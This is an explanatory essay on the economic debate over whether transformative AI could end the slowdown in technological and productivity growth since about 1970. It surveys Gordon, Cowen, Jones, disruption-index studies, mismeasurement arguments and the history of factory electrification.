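# Could transformative AI end the era of incremental technological change?

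## What the slowdown argument says

The slowdown argument is that technology will probably change over the next few decades much as it has since about 1970. Its proponents claim that in rich countries, above all the United States, computing and communications have changed enormously since then, while most other technology (cars, kitchens, power stations, aircraft, building materials) has improved in small steps. The economist Tyler Cowen gave this claim its best-known name in his 2011 pamphlet *The Great Stagnation*. The investor Peter Thiel described it as progress in the world of bits without much progress in the world of atoms, and the economist Robert Gordon has done the most to support it with statistics.

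Advanced machine learning is now the main reason people give for rejecting the slowdown forecast. The usual reply is that people made similar predictions about other technologies, many of which arrived late or never arrived.

### The premises

Set out in steps, the argument is short.

1. Since about 1970, technological change outside computing has been incremental.
2. The near future will resemble the recent past unless there is a specific reason to expect otherwise.
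3. So radical technological change in the next few decades is unlikely.

Line 3 follows only if nobody can give a good enough "specific reason", and most of the dispute about AI is over that clause.

This argument combines claims from several authors, none of whom stated it in this form. Some who supply the first premise do not accept the conclusion. Cowen, according to the newsletter Roots of Progress, predicted around the time of his book that the stagnation would end within twenty years, and Thiel blames a culture grown averse to risk, which a society could in principle change. Gordon comes closest to holding all three lines. Gordon (2014), in *The Demise of U.S. Economic Growth*, assumed that innovation over the next 40 years would keep the pace of the previous four decades, which is the second premise applied to a specific period. But he based most of his gloomy forecast for ordinary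 incomes on an aging population, stalled schooling, inequality and public debt, and only part of it on technology.

The second premise is a rule about the burden of proof. *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, an article in The Gradient by a journalist and an AI researcher, defends a version of it. The article argues that steam, electricity and computers all changed the world, yet trend growth in the leading economy has never exceeded 3% a year per person, so "only strong evidence" should make anyone expect something hugely different. It also concedes that growth was once close to zero and then took off, which is a weakness in the rule. British income per person grew by only 0.2% a year between 1270 and 1700, according to estimates cited in Gordon (2018), *Declining American economic growth despite ongoing innovation*. Someone in 1700 who extrapolated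 from those four centuries would have missed the Industrial Revolution. The rule is a sensible default, but it fails when growth accelerates sharply, and this debate is about whether AI could cause such an acceleration.

Electricity did not change the growth trend, but in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026) thinks it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will speed up growth after 150 years of stability. In an earlier abstract of the essay, Jones wrote that AI is in one sense just the latest in a line of great technologies, but that automating intelligence itself arguably has broader effects. Inventions come from people looking for them, so if machines can do the looking, the supply of human inventors will no longer limit invention.

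The record of failed predictions counts against this. The Gradient's essay lists the 1954 hope of nuclear electricity "too cheap to meter", the advice to stop training radiologists because AI would replace them, and a review of 31 industry predictions about self-driving cars, which found that all 27 whose dates had passed were wrong. This record is good evidence that people who announce revolutions get the dates wrong, but weaker evidence that the revolutions never come. Driverless taxis did arrive, and in September 2025 Jones told an audience at the San Francisco Fed that he was sure they had all ridden in a Waymo.

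### Measuring technological change

Economists can't count inventions and weigh their importance, so they infer the pace of technological change from labor productivity, which is output per hour worked. ITIF, a Washington think tank on technology policy, puts U.S. labor productivity growth at 2.3% a year from 1947 to 2007 and 1.6% since in *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?* (2025).

Output per hour can rise because workers have more machines or more schooling, with no new technology at all. Total factor productivity (TFP), output per unit of labor and capital combined, is an attempt to strip those causes out. Merchants and Mechanics' *One Hundred and Fifty Years of American Growth* (2017), a blog explainer of Gordon's work, gives the formula in words:

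growth of output per hour = growth of TFP + *b* × (growth of capital per hour) + (1 − *b*) × (growth of skills)

Here *b*, a number between 0 and 1 estimated from the data, is the weight of capital in production. Suppose *b* is one third, output per hour grows by 2% a year, capital per hour by 2.4% and skills by 0.6%. Capital then accounts for 0.8 percentage points and skills for 0.4, which leaves 0.8 for TFP.

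TFP is a residual, so it includes everything the other terms miss, such as changes in how firms organize work and measurement errors. Gordon repeats the old description of it as "a measure of our ignorance". He also objects that firms mostly buy new machines because someone has invented better ones, so subtracting capital's contribution also removes some of technology's. He therefore often uses labor productivity, adjusted for education. The two measures usually move together, but they don't have to.

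A general purpose technology spreads across most of the economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. Electricity is the standard example, and others include the internal combustion engine and the semiconductor. Transformative AI, in the strict sense, is AI that would affect the economy and society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The Gradient's essay also ties the term to observed economic effects, because a system might pass every test on a list and still lack some ability that real work needs. Writers also use "transformative" more loosely. The same essay grants that AI could be "transformative" in the way the internet was, which is a much smaller effect than the strict sense requires.

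### How large a change?

"Radical" in the conclusion is vague, and people on opposite sides sometimes have different magnitudes in mind. It helps to separate three.

A *new wave* is a rise in productivity growth similar to those that earlier general purpose technologies brought, roughly 1 to 1.5 percentage points a year for a decade or two. The American internet boom was a short wave. By Gordon's figures, labor productivity growth rose from 1.38% a year in 1972–96 to 2.54% in 1996–2004, then fell to 1.33%. A full-length wave would make a country between a tenth and a third richer than it would otherwise have been.

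A *break with the pattern* is sustained growth faster than any leading economy has achieved before, so a trend above the 3% ceiling.

*Explosive growth* is the extreme form of such a break: about ten times the usual rate in today's richest economies, or 20 to 30% a year. The economist Matt Clancy, whom AEI's *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely. Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction* quotes, points out that ten years at 20% would pack in about 90 years of progress at the twentieth century's 2%. Ninety years, he adds, took people from covered wagons to rockets. (AEI is the American Enterprise Institute, another Washington think tank.)

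Small differences in growth rates compound, and doubling times make that easier to see. Income growing at an annual rate *g* doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years. For low rates, dividing 70 by the percentage rate gives approximately the same answer.

| Growth of income per person, per year | Years to double | Income after 20 years, from a start of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9% (Gordon's 2014 forecast for the US) | 77 | 120 |
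| 2% (US average over 150 years) | 35 | 149 |
| 3% (ceiling for a leading economy so far) | 23 | 181 |
| 5% (one possible break with the pattern) | 14 | 265 |
| 20% (explosive growth, low end) | 3.8 | about 3,800 |
| 30% (explosive growth, high end) | 2.6 | about 19,000 |

The slowdown argument clearly contradicts the bottom three rows. Whether it also rules out a new wave depends on which of two ways one interprets the recent past.

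### Two baselines

One baseline for future growth is the past growth of income. In *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth*, Jones (2023) plots US gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything a country produces in a year) per person since the 1870s on a scale where steady growth makes a straight line. A line rising 2% a year fits remarkably well, through electrification, two world wars, antibiotics and the internet. Someone who trusts this trend would expect GDP per person to keep growing at 2% a year.

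The other baseline is productivity, which has not been steady at all. Gordon's 2018 figures, in percent per year, compare years with similar unemployment, so that booms and recessions do not distort the rates:

| | 1920–1970 | 1970–2006 | 2006–2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per hour | 2.82 | 1.75 | 0.97 |
| Hours per person | −0.36 | 0.00 | −0.62 |
| Output per person | 2.46 | 1.75 | 0.35 |

TFP slowed as well. In American private business, Jones finds, it grew by 1.1% a year from 1990 to 2003 and by 0.6% afterwards.

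Income per person stayed on trend while productivity growth slowed, partly because more people had jobs. Output per person equals output per hour times hours per person, so the two growth rates add up. Between 1972 and 1996 productivity grew by only 1.38% a year, but hours per person rose by 0.57% a year as women moved into paid work in large numbers and the baby boomers reached working age. Income per person therefore grew by 1.95% a year, almost as fast as in the previous eight decades.

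Of the 2% annual growth in income per person since the 1950s, Jones attributes about 0.5 percentage points to rising schooling, 0.2 to the growing share of the population in work, and the remaining 1.3 to TFP. He divides the TFP portion into 0.7 points from putting a growing share of the country's effort into research, 0.3 from a better match of people to jobs (fewer barriers against women and Black Americans in the professions, for instance), and 0.3 from population growth, which brings more people to look for ideas. He warns that these splits are rough, especially the research figure. Because rising research effort adds to TFP growth, the TFP slowdown would presumably have been worse without it.

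Most of these sources of growth are temporary, because a country cannot keep raising the share of its people who work, attend university or do research. Jones estimates that only the 0.3 points from population growth could last in the long run, and birth rates are falling.

The baselines agree well but not perfectly. In Gordon's table, income growth slowed after 1970 and nearly stopped after 2006. His recent figures divide by the population aged 16 and over, which is one reason they do not match Jones's line exactly. Gordon also observes that a 150-year chart hides the recent slowdown. American income per person was only 1.1% higher in 2013 than in 2007, while the 2% trend implied a 12% increase.

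The two baselines support different conclusions. The income line includes electrification, the car and the computer, so "more of the same" on that line means more inventions of that order, with growth still at 2%. Daily life could still change a great deal. Jones suggests that a new general purpose technology every few decades may be what has kept the line straight, and that AI may only keep it straight a while longer. The first premise, that change has been incremental, therefore has to rest on the productivity record instead. Adding 1 to 1.5 percentage points to ITIF's recent 1.6% would raise labor productivity growth to between 2.6 and 3.1% a year, which is about the rate of 1920–1970. That would end the slowdown as Gordon describes it, but would not by itself be unprecedented.

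### Whether, and when

The phrase "the next few decades" in the conclusion conflates whether a large change will come with how soon it will come. In *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk at the San Francisco Fed, Jones (2025) said that he expects AI to change things profoundly over 25 years, though not necessarily over five. He noted that new technologies take decades to spread because firms have to redesign factories and reorganize work around them. A review of his 2026 essay on the economics blog Conversable Economist concludes that the effect on total growth will probably be modest "for a decade or two". The figures in 2030 may therefore match the slowdown argument's predictions without showing which side is right about 2050.

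In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) collected experts' forecasts and examined why they differed. Most of the disagreement came from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less from different beliefs about the pace of AI progress.

The main rival views also disagree on this point. Gordon expects innovation to continue at roughly the pace of the last half-century, with AI as just another digital technology. ITIF hopes that AI will be the next engine of growth and revive weak productivity growth, much as earlier general purpose technologies did. A more radical view holds that once machines can do most work, including invention, growth will be faster than ever before. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, argue that production depends on its weak links, the tasks it cannot do without,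 and that the slowest of these will restrain any explosion in growth. The last two views are partly compatible, since Jones thinks that growth could accelerate but that weak links will delay it.

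## The view that change has slowed and will stay incremental

Gordon bases his version of the slowdown argument more on history than on forecasts. His book *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) describes an ordinary American home of 1870, which had no electricity, piped gas, telephone, running water or sewer. Someone in the family, usually the wife, carried water and fuel in and waste out. By 1940 most city homes had most of these connections, and many families also owned a car, a radio and a refrigerator. Gordon traces the change mainly to electricity and the internal combustion engine, which inventors got working between about 1870 and 1900. Later improvements on them, such as air conditioning, jet airliners and interstate highways, kept productivity growing quickly until about 1970.

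### Inventions that could happen only once

Much of that progress, in his view, could happen only once. A population that has moved from farms to cities can't move there again. Taps freed women from hauling water, and better taps can't repeat that gain. Heating and air conditioning already keep rooms comfortable all year, so there is no better temperature to aim for. Travel went from the speed of a horse to that of a jet in little more than a century, but today's airliners fly no faster than the Boeing 707 of 1958.

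This argument is more persuasive than a trend line alone because it gives a reason why growth slowed. But it covers only needs that people have already met. It can't rule out inventions that serve other needs, or a better way of doing research, which would help with inventions of every kind.

Bush Center's *Gordon's Challenge to Growth Believers* also retells a choice that Gordon gives his audiences. They can keep everything invented before 2002, including a Windows 98 laptop and running water with indoor toilets, but nothing newer. Or they can keep everything invented since 2002, including the iPhone and Facebook, but give up the running water and toilets. People laugh because nearly everyone would keep the plumbing. The choice shows how much the older inventions matter, but it is weaker evidence of a slowdown. It compares about ten years of inventions with one of the most useful inventions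 of all time, and most decades before 1970 would fall short in that comparison too.

### The surge of 1995–2004

Productivity statistics are stronger evidence of a slowdown. According to Gordon's book, American total factor productivity grew by 1.89% a year from 1920 to 1970 but by only 0.57% a year from 1970 to 1994. Growth recovered to 1.03% between 1994 and 2004, then fell to 0.40% in the following decade.

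The recovery matters to both sides because it is the clearest effect that computers have had on the productivity figures. Gordon attributes it to firms replacing paper, typewriters and filing cabinets with networked computers during those ten years, while shops brought in barcode scanners and electronic stock control. Switching over raises a firm's output per hour once, so national growth speeds up while many firms are switching and drops back when they have finished. He thinks the switch was largely complete by about 2005. On his figures, the surge left American workers producing about a tenth more per hour than they would have at the earlier pace, which is small beside fifty years of growth at the rates of 1920–70. Economists who expect more from digital technology reply that its gains take a long time to appear.

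Gordon (2018), in *Why Has Economic Growth Slowed When Innovation Appears to be Accelerating?*, found that growth in total output fell from 3.2% a year in 1970–2006 to 1.4% in 2006–16, and that slower productivity growth accounted for only half of the fall. The rest must come from slower growth in hours worked, which a shortage of inventions does not explain.

### The headwinds

Gordon calls such non-technological brakes "headwinds". *Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?* (Gordon, 2012) lists six: demography, education, inequality, globalization, energy and the environment, and debt. Together, he argued, they would cut long-run U.S. growth to half or less of its 1.9% annual rate since 1860, even if innovation continued at its pace of the two decades before 2007.

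Two years later, in *The Demise of U.S. Economic Growth*, he cut the list to four and subtracted their effects one at a time. He started from labor productivity growth of 1.3% a year. An aging population works fewer hours per person, which brings growth in output per person down to 0.9%. If inequality keeps rising, the richest 1% take a disproportionate share, and income growth for everyone else is 0.4%. Public debt must at some point lead to higher taxes or lower benefits, leaving 0.2% for disposable income. Education, the fourth item, affects productivity growth itself. Schooling rose through most of the twentieth century and made workers more productive, but it has now nearly stopped rising.

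ITIF's *Robert Gordon's Cassandra World* (2014), a hostile reply, objects that Gordon's paper has little to do with economic growth and a lot to do with taxes, transfers and income inequality. The objection is fair for the last two subtractions, which concern who receives income and not how much the country produces, but it doesn't apply to the 1.3%. Gordon did not need to predict any further slowdown in invention to reach that figure, because he thought the slowdown had already happened around 1970.

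### Low-hanging fruit and a general deceleration

Cowen gives a similar account in *The Great Stagnation* but expects the slowdown to end. Americans, he wrote, had spent three centuries picking low-hanging fruit: free land, clever children who weren't yet going to college, and the large inventions that Gordon also describes. By about 1973 they had used up most of it, but such sources of growth can recover, and new ones can appear. *Draft for comment*, a forum essay on the stagnation debate, points out that Gordon seems to regard the slowdown as natural, whereas the subtitle of Cowen's book says America "will (eventually) feel better".

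Danny Dorling, a geographer at Oxford, makes the widest claim of the three. His book *Slowdown* (2020) argues that slowing down is now normal in population, family size and much else besides technology, with global temperature as the main exception. Dorling plots the level of each quantity against its rate of change, which shows when growth is slowing even though the quantity is still rising. World population, his best example, is still growing, but its growth rate has fallen from a peak of about 2% a year in the 1960s to below 1% now. He thinks the slowdown is mostly good news, since a slower world could be more stable and more equal.

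The population figures are solid, and they matter for technology because fewer people eventually means fewer inventors. Inferring a general law of slowdown from them is much weaker. Falling birth rates don't make it harder to improve a battery, and the slowing of many curves doesn't explain why the next one should slow too. Dorling also published the book two years before ChatGPT, when it was natural to assume that inventors would continue to be human.

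### More researchers for the same progress

Gordon and Cowen both infer a shortage of good new ideas from slow productivity growth. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, looked for it more directly, by comparing what research delivers with what goes into it. (Jones is the Charles Jones of the previous section.) They start from a simple identity:

growth rate of technology = research productivity × number of researchers

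Research productivity is the growth rate divided by the number of researchers. That number is spending on research and development divided by the wage of highly skilled workers. It measures how many people the money could have hired, so rising salaries are not counted as rising research effort.

Moore's law is their best-known case. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades, or about 35% a year with continuous compounding. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Each researcher therefore contributes about one eighteenth as much to growth, a fall in research productivity of about 7% a year.

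Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern almost everywhere they looked. Conversable Economist's *Is It Getting Harder for Research to Boost Productivity?* (2020) summarizes several of the results. In farming, the number of researchers rose while growth in crop yields fell. In medicine, the effort going into new drugs rose ninefold. Research productivity there had fallen by a factor of 11 by 2007, then recovered somewhat, and by 2014 was down by a factor of 5. The ninefold rise in effort and fivefold fall in productivity imply that the yearly flow of new drugs grew by about 80%. Cancer deaths fell, but each further reduction took more publications and more clinical trials. Among firms listed on the stock market, they measured research output by growth in sales, employment and market value, and found research productivity falling at most companies, by around 10% a year on average. For the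 United States as a whole, they calculate that research effort has to double every 13 years, or grow by about 5.5% a year, just to keep income per person growing at a constant rate. The blog Nintil mentions a follow-up study by Philipp Boeing and Paul Hünermund that found a decline outside the United States as well.

How much this helps the slowdown argument depends on whether research effort keeps growing. Chip density kept doubling during the period they studied because companies kept hiring researchers. *Draft for comment* makes the more general point that ideas getting harder to find does not imply stagnation, since a growing number of researchers can make up for it. Growth slows only when the number of researchers stops rising fast enough, which is likely with human researchers, given the limits that Jones describes. The models that predict much faster growth start from the question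 of whether machines could supply the missing effort.

In *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, the agricultural economists Alston and Pardey (2022) also object to the measurement, which divides this year's growth by this year's researchers. Research adds to a stock of knowledge that pays off over many years, so this year's growth owes a lot to work done long ago. That knowledge also wears out, which could matter a great deal. When a plant breeder develops a new wheat to replace a variety that pests have adapted to, the work is useful but doesn't appear as growth. The delay matters less than it seems, because if the number of researchers grows steadily and every project pays off after 20 years, dividing by today's researchers understates research productivity by the same factor every year. That makes the level too low but can't produce a decline.

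Conversable Economist lists several further doubts. Chips may be an unusual case, because their makers are running into physical limits. Laboratories may be finding plenty of ideas that firms are slow to turn into products. American research spending has also stayed near 2.5% of GDP for decades, so if that share is the right measure of effort, effort has hardly risen. This last doubt is the easiest to answer, since a constant share of a growing economy pays for a growing number of researchers. Slow adoption is harder to dismiss, and would mean that the economy's problem is with diffusion rather than invention.

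### Are papers and patents less disruptive?

Some researchers have tried to measure the novelty of ideas themselves. In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that scientific papers and patents had become steadily less "disruptive" since the middle of the twentieth century. Their study covered 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents, according to the University of Minnesota, Funk's university, in its announcement *Science and technology are becoming less disruptive*.

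Their measure, the CD index (for consolidation and disruption), looks at who cites a paper in the five years after it appears. If later authors cite the paper and ignore the older work in its reference list, the index treats the paper as having made that older work obsolete. If they cite both, the paper has consolidated what came before. The formula is

CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

where F is the number of later papers that cite only the paper in question, B the number that cite both it and at least one of its references, and R the number that cite its references but not the paper itself. Suppose 60 later papers fall under F, 20 under B and 20 under R. The index is then (60 − 20)/100, or 0.4. It runs from −1 to 1. In the 2023 data the average for the social sciences fell from about 0.54 in 1945 to 0.04 in 2010, according to *Is science really running out of disruption?* (2026), a blog post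 on the controversy.

A paper with no references gets a perfect score of 1 from a single citation, because B and R are then zero. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, found about 972,000 papers and 142,000 patents with that score in the 2023 data. A bug in plotting software had left them out of the published histograms, but the averages still included them. Most of the top-scoring entries whose records the team could check listed no references. The team looked up the original documents for 100 such papers and 100 such patents, and found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did have references, which the databases had failed to record. Older records have more of these gaps. If a tenth of one year's entries wrongly score 1, they raise that year's average by up to about 0.1, so better record-keeping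 alone can make originality appear to fall.

Holst and colleagues then left out the papers with perfect scores, and the decline almost disappeared. For patents it shrank substantially but remained. They also shuffled the citations at random, keeping the number each paper gave and received, and got nearly the same decline. This suggests that the measured decline doesn't reflect a loss of originality, since it also appears when the links between papers are random.

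Nature published a version of this criticism on August 12, 2026, together with a reply. Under its new, more cautious title, as listed by VUB (2026), Holst's university in Brussels, dataset artefacts "can partially drive" the measured decline. In a preprint of their reply, Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) had already argued that the decline persists when they use the critics' own data, exclusions and regression model. INSEAD, the business school where Park now works, describes the remaining decline as equal to the gap between an average paper and one by a Nobel laureate. It adds that a fifth of the works in the critics' data are not research but editorials, obituaries and even children's books, which by their nature cite nothing. The comparison with laureates shows a large decline only if the index clearly separates their papers from ordinary ones. The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn't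 slowing after all* reports that the two teams also disagree about whether the critics properly reconstructed the original dataset, which is not public.

Alexander Petersen and colleagues instead blame citation inflation. As reference lists grow longer, a later paper is more likely to cite something on a given paper's list, which lowers that paper's score. The Economist notes that, on their reanalysis, disruptiveness may even have risen between 2005 and 2015. *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents* (2023) finds that the number of highly disruptive patents has increased since 1980, particularly in information technology. *Is science really running out of disruption?* summarizes the argument of Jens Newig and thirteen co-authors, who doubt that the index means much even with perfect data. A good review article that later authors cite in place of the studies it covers will score as disruptive,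 although it has overturned nothing.

The 2023 authors and other colleagues have since collected the wider evidence in *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which lists 105 studies, most of which report a decline. The most useful ones don't rely on citations. One analysis of the wording of American patents found that their disruptive potential had fallen by 2010 to about a quarter of its peak. Two others, which built networks of similar car models and similar mobile phones, found that newer products tended to be less disruptive. The old problem may recur here, however, since a company's first phone has few or no predecessors in the data to resemble. INSEAD cites more than 100 independent studies, but the collection is less independent than that suggests, because it includes its authors' own reply to Holst. Several entries also report stable or rising disruptiveness.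 One of these found an upward trend in AI research after 2014, although another study found AI patents becoming less disruptive over the past two decades.

One entry in the list suggests how the different findings might fit together. In a set of 41 million papers, the share with a positive disruption score fell from nearly half in 1965 to under a fifth in 2020, while the number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same. If that is right, science still produces major departures at its old rate, along with far more ordinary work. This resembles Bloom and colleagues' finding that the same progress takes much more effort, which is quite different from science running out of ideas. A low score doesn't mean a small effect on the economy either. Each generation of computer chips built closely on the one before, and together they changed almost every office in the world.

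### Gains that GDP does not count

The slowdown may be partly an illusion, because GDP mostly counts what people pay for, and people now get maps, search, encyclopedias and video calls for free. According to Conversable Economist's summary, Bloom and colleagues concede that unmeasured gains of this kind could affect their results.

Unmeasured gains can explain the slowdown only if the statistics have missed more growth since it began than they did before. On ITIF's figures, American labor productivity has grown about 0.7 percentage points a year more slowly since 2007 than before. To close that gap, free digital goods would have had to add value worth about 0.7% of output every year, on top of whatever the statistics were already missing. After 18 years, that would total around 13% of everything the country produces.

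Chad Syverson, an economist at the University of Chicago, ran a fuller version of this test in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown* (2017). He estimated that measured output was close to $3 trillion a year lower than it would have been without the slowdown since 2004. The largest existing estimate of the internet's uncounted benefits covered less than a third of that gap. He also found that productivity had slowed in dozens of countries, and that the slowdown was no worse where people used digital technology more. It should have been worse there if free apps were hiding the growth.

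Gordon replies that the statistics missed even more in the past. Price indexes captured little of the benefit of replacing a kerosene lamp with an electric bulb, or an outhouse with a bathroom, and GDP did not include the value of the children's lives saved by clean water. Correcting the figures for both periods might therefore make the slowdown look worse. This is hard to quantify, but together with Syverson's results it means that mismeasurement explains at most a small part of the slowdown.

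### From a past slowdown to a future one

Even if the slowdown is real, it could end. Productivity growth has changed pace abruptly several times, and projecting the latest rate forward has been a poor way to predict these changes. A forecast made this way in 1995 would have missed the internet boom, and one made in 2004 would have missed the slump that followed.

This is less of a problem for Gordon than it might seem. His 2014 forecast used the average of the previous four decades, which includes the boom, so only a bigger boom would prove him wrong. His reasons for ruling that out are weaker than his account of the past. He claims that many gains happen only once, which explains why travel and plumbing stopped improving, but research has no obvious point at which there is nothing left to gain, as there is when a room reaches a comfortable temperature. In his 2016 book, he judged that technologies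 including AI, robots, 3D printing and driverless cars would continue existing trends, but he was assessing them as they were ten years ago.

Gordon has also bet on his view, taking the other side of a wager by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson that American productivity growth outside farming and government would average more than 1.8% a year from the start of 2020 to the end of 2029. Gordon pointed out that it had averaged only 1.1% in the 2010s. According to Geekway's *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, a newsletter by a business partner of Brynjolfsson's, Brynjolfsson had not yet claimed victory after the 2025 figures came out, though he thought AI's benefits were beginning to arrive. The bet tests Gordon's pessimism more than it tests any radical prediction, because growth of 1.8% would be 0.7 points better than the 2010s, which is less than the 1 to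 1.5 points of a new wave.

Cowen has moved further since 2011, when he thought the problem was a lack of large inventions. Cowen (2025), in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, treats AI as such an invention and says he is as optimistic about the technology as the people who work on it. He still expects it to add only about half a percentage point to annual economic growth, which he calls "very much a guess". His main reason is that when some industries become very productive, their products get cheap and a growing share of spending goes to industries that improve slowly. In a January 2026 interview summarized by TBPN Digest's *Tyler Cowen* (2026), he kept the same estimate and counted government, nonprofits, universities and health care, roughly half the economy, among the slow industries.

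Cowen also cites the record of total growth, which he says has rarely strayed far from 2% a year even though North America is now unrecognizable from what it was in 1600. That record is a reason to doubt forecasts of 20%, but it gives little support to the idea that technology will stand still. An extra half a percentage point of growth a year for 40 years would make the country about a fifth richer than it would otherwise have been, roughly the same gain as an extra full point a year for 20 years. Cowen's forecast thus amounts to a modest new wave of growth, so gradual that, as he says, many people would not notice it from one year to the next.

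## The view that AI is the next general purpose technology

In an op-ed in late 2012, Robert Gordon argued that the inventions optimists were counting on, including new drugs, shale gas, 3-D printing, small robots and driverless cars, would do little for growth. Kevin Drum, a blogger at Mother Jones, replied that December that Gordon had left out the most important one, artificial intelligence. He compared the omission to writing about the future of sports in 1960 without mentioning television. Drum thought Gordon should have argued either that AI would never work or that it would add little to growth if it did.

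Gordon did discuss AI in his 2016 book. Drum thought AI was the only foreseeable invention that could rival electrification as a source of further inventions. Economists have since built on that idea, arguing that AI is the next general purpose technology and will bring a new wave of productivity growth, but only after a delay like the one that followed the arrival of electric power.

### Four explanations for a paradox

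By 2017, AI software could label photographs with an error rate below 5%, about the same as a person's. Yet American labor productivity had grown by only 1.3% a year since 2005, less than half its rate in the decade before. *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2017) offered four possible explanations for this mismatch.

- False hopes: AI will have modest effects in a few industries, and productivity growth will stay low until the optimists give up.
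- Mismeasurement: people already enjoy the gains, but the statistics miss them.
- Concentrated gains: a few firms capture the benefits, and rivals waste much of the rest fighting over them. Two of the most profitable uses of AI at the time were aiming online advertisements and trading shares, where one firm's gain is often another's loss.
- Lags: the gains are real but still to come, because firms need years to install a new technology and work out how to use it.

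They favored lags as the explanation. Several studies, including Syverson's own, had already found that mismeasurement could explain little of the slowdown. The gap between leading firms and average ones had widened, which fits the third explanation, but gains can be unequal without being wasted, and the waste would have to be enormous to cancel the benefits of a major technology. They could not rule out false hopes and said only that it was too early to dismiss the optimists. Lags appealed to them partly because both halves of the puzzle could then be true, though that isn't evidence that the explanation is right.

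They also did some arithmetic to show that large gains were plausible. About 3.5 million Americans drove vehicles for a living in 2016, out of 122 million private workers outside farming. If self-driving vehicles cut the number of drivers needed to 1.5 million, 120 million people could produce what 122 million had, raising output per worker by 1.7%. Spread over ten years, that would add 0.17 percentage points to annual productivity growth. Automating 60% of call-center work would add about 0.1 points more. A new wave needs 1 to 1.5 points a year, so AI would have to deliver at least six gains as large as the one from driverless vehicles in the same decade. The case therefore depends on AI being a general purpose technology, with uses that nobody has thought of yet.

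### Does a slow decade predict another?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also challenged the slowdown argument. Using US data from 1948 to 2016, they compared productivity growth in each ten-year period with growth in the next ten. A correlation of 1 would mean that one decade's growth perfectly predicts the next decade's, and 0 would mean that it doesn't help at all. They found correlations of 0.09 for labor productivity and 0.15 for TFP, neither statistically distinguishable from zero. *Unpacking the AI-Productivity Paradox*, a shorter version of the article in MIT Sloan Management Review, concluded that the slowdown gives no information about future productivity growth.

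That is too strong, because the data cover fewer than seven separate decades, and with so few observations a fairly close link between one decade and the next could go undetected. If the correlation really is zero, the sensible forecast is the long-run average, which would be an improvement on the years after 2005 but not a new wave. The result is a weaker objection to a forecast based on a longer average, such as Gordon's. Anyone who expects a wave needs a reason from outside the productivity figures, and the usual one is the history of electricity.

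### The electric motor

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. David (1990), in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, replied that electricity had once looked just as disappointing. Thomas Edison built power stations in New York and London in the early 1880s, and within a few years the first electric motors were running factory machinery. But according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*, motors still provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1900.

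The reason was the way factories were laid out. A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. According to HNN, a history news site, owners therefore stacked their factories on several floors around the engine, and all the belts ran at the same speed. Owners who bought electric motors mostly kept this arrangement. Under "group drive", a motor turned one section of shaft, which ran a group of machines. This saved some energy but left the building and the order of work much as they were.

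The larger gains came from "unit drive", which gave each machine its own motor. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) describes how this changed factories. Wires could run anywhere, so managers could place machines in the order of the work and move materials through the plant faster. Factories no longer had to support heavy overhead shafts, so they could be light, single-story buildings. Workers could also change one department without stopping the whole plant.

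Factory owners took about forty years to make this change, partly because it did not pay to scrap a serviceable steam plant and build an electric one. Purchased electricity also stayed expensive until about 1914–17, when large regional power companies brought the price down, helped by political changes that freed them from regulation by individual towns. In the 1920s firms invested heavily in new plants, which they could design for electricity from the start. Electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50% in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929.

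Brynjolfsson and his co-authors attribute more of the delay to managers who were so good at the old way of working that they could not see the new one. But *Gains from factory electrification* (2025), which compares individual factories in North Carolina between 1905 and 1926, finds that many did not electrify even though the gains were large, and points to finance and infrastructure as obstacles. A manager may understand what a technology could do but be unable to get a loan or connect to a power line.

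In the three decades before 1919, TFP in American manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year. From 1919 to 1929, David and Wright report, it grew by more than 5% a year, and growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups. Industries that electrified more got more output from each unit of capital, and this link grew stronger over the decade. That is good evidence that electricity was part of the cause. The faster growth also lasted. Devine (1983) puts growth in manufacturing output per hour at 1.3% a year before 1919 and 3.1% afterwards.

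Electricity was only one cause of the boom. Mass immigration from Europe stopped during the First World War, and Congress then restricted it. After 1920, hourly industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher relative to general prices than a decade earlier, so employers had a strong reason to save labor. They hired more carefully and kept workers longer. Henry Ford's assembly methods also spread in these years. David and Wright therefore reject a purely technological explanation. The boom was also much stronger in manufacturing, where TFP rose by 76% over the decade, than in the private economy as a whole, where it rose by about 22%, or roughly 2% a year. David (1989) had warned that the comparison between dynamos and computers would have many limitations if taken very literally.

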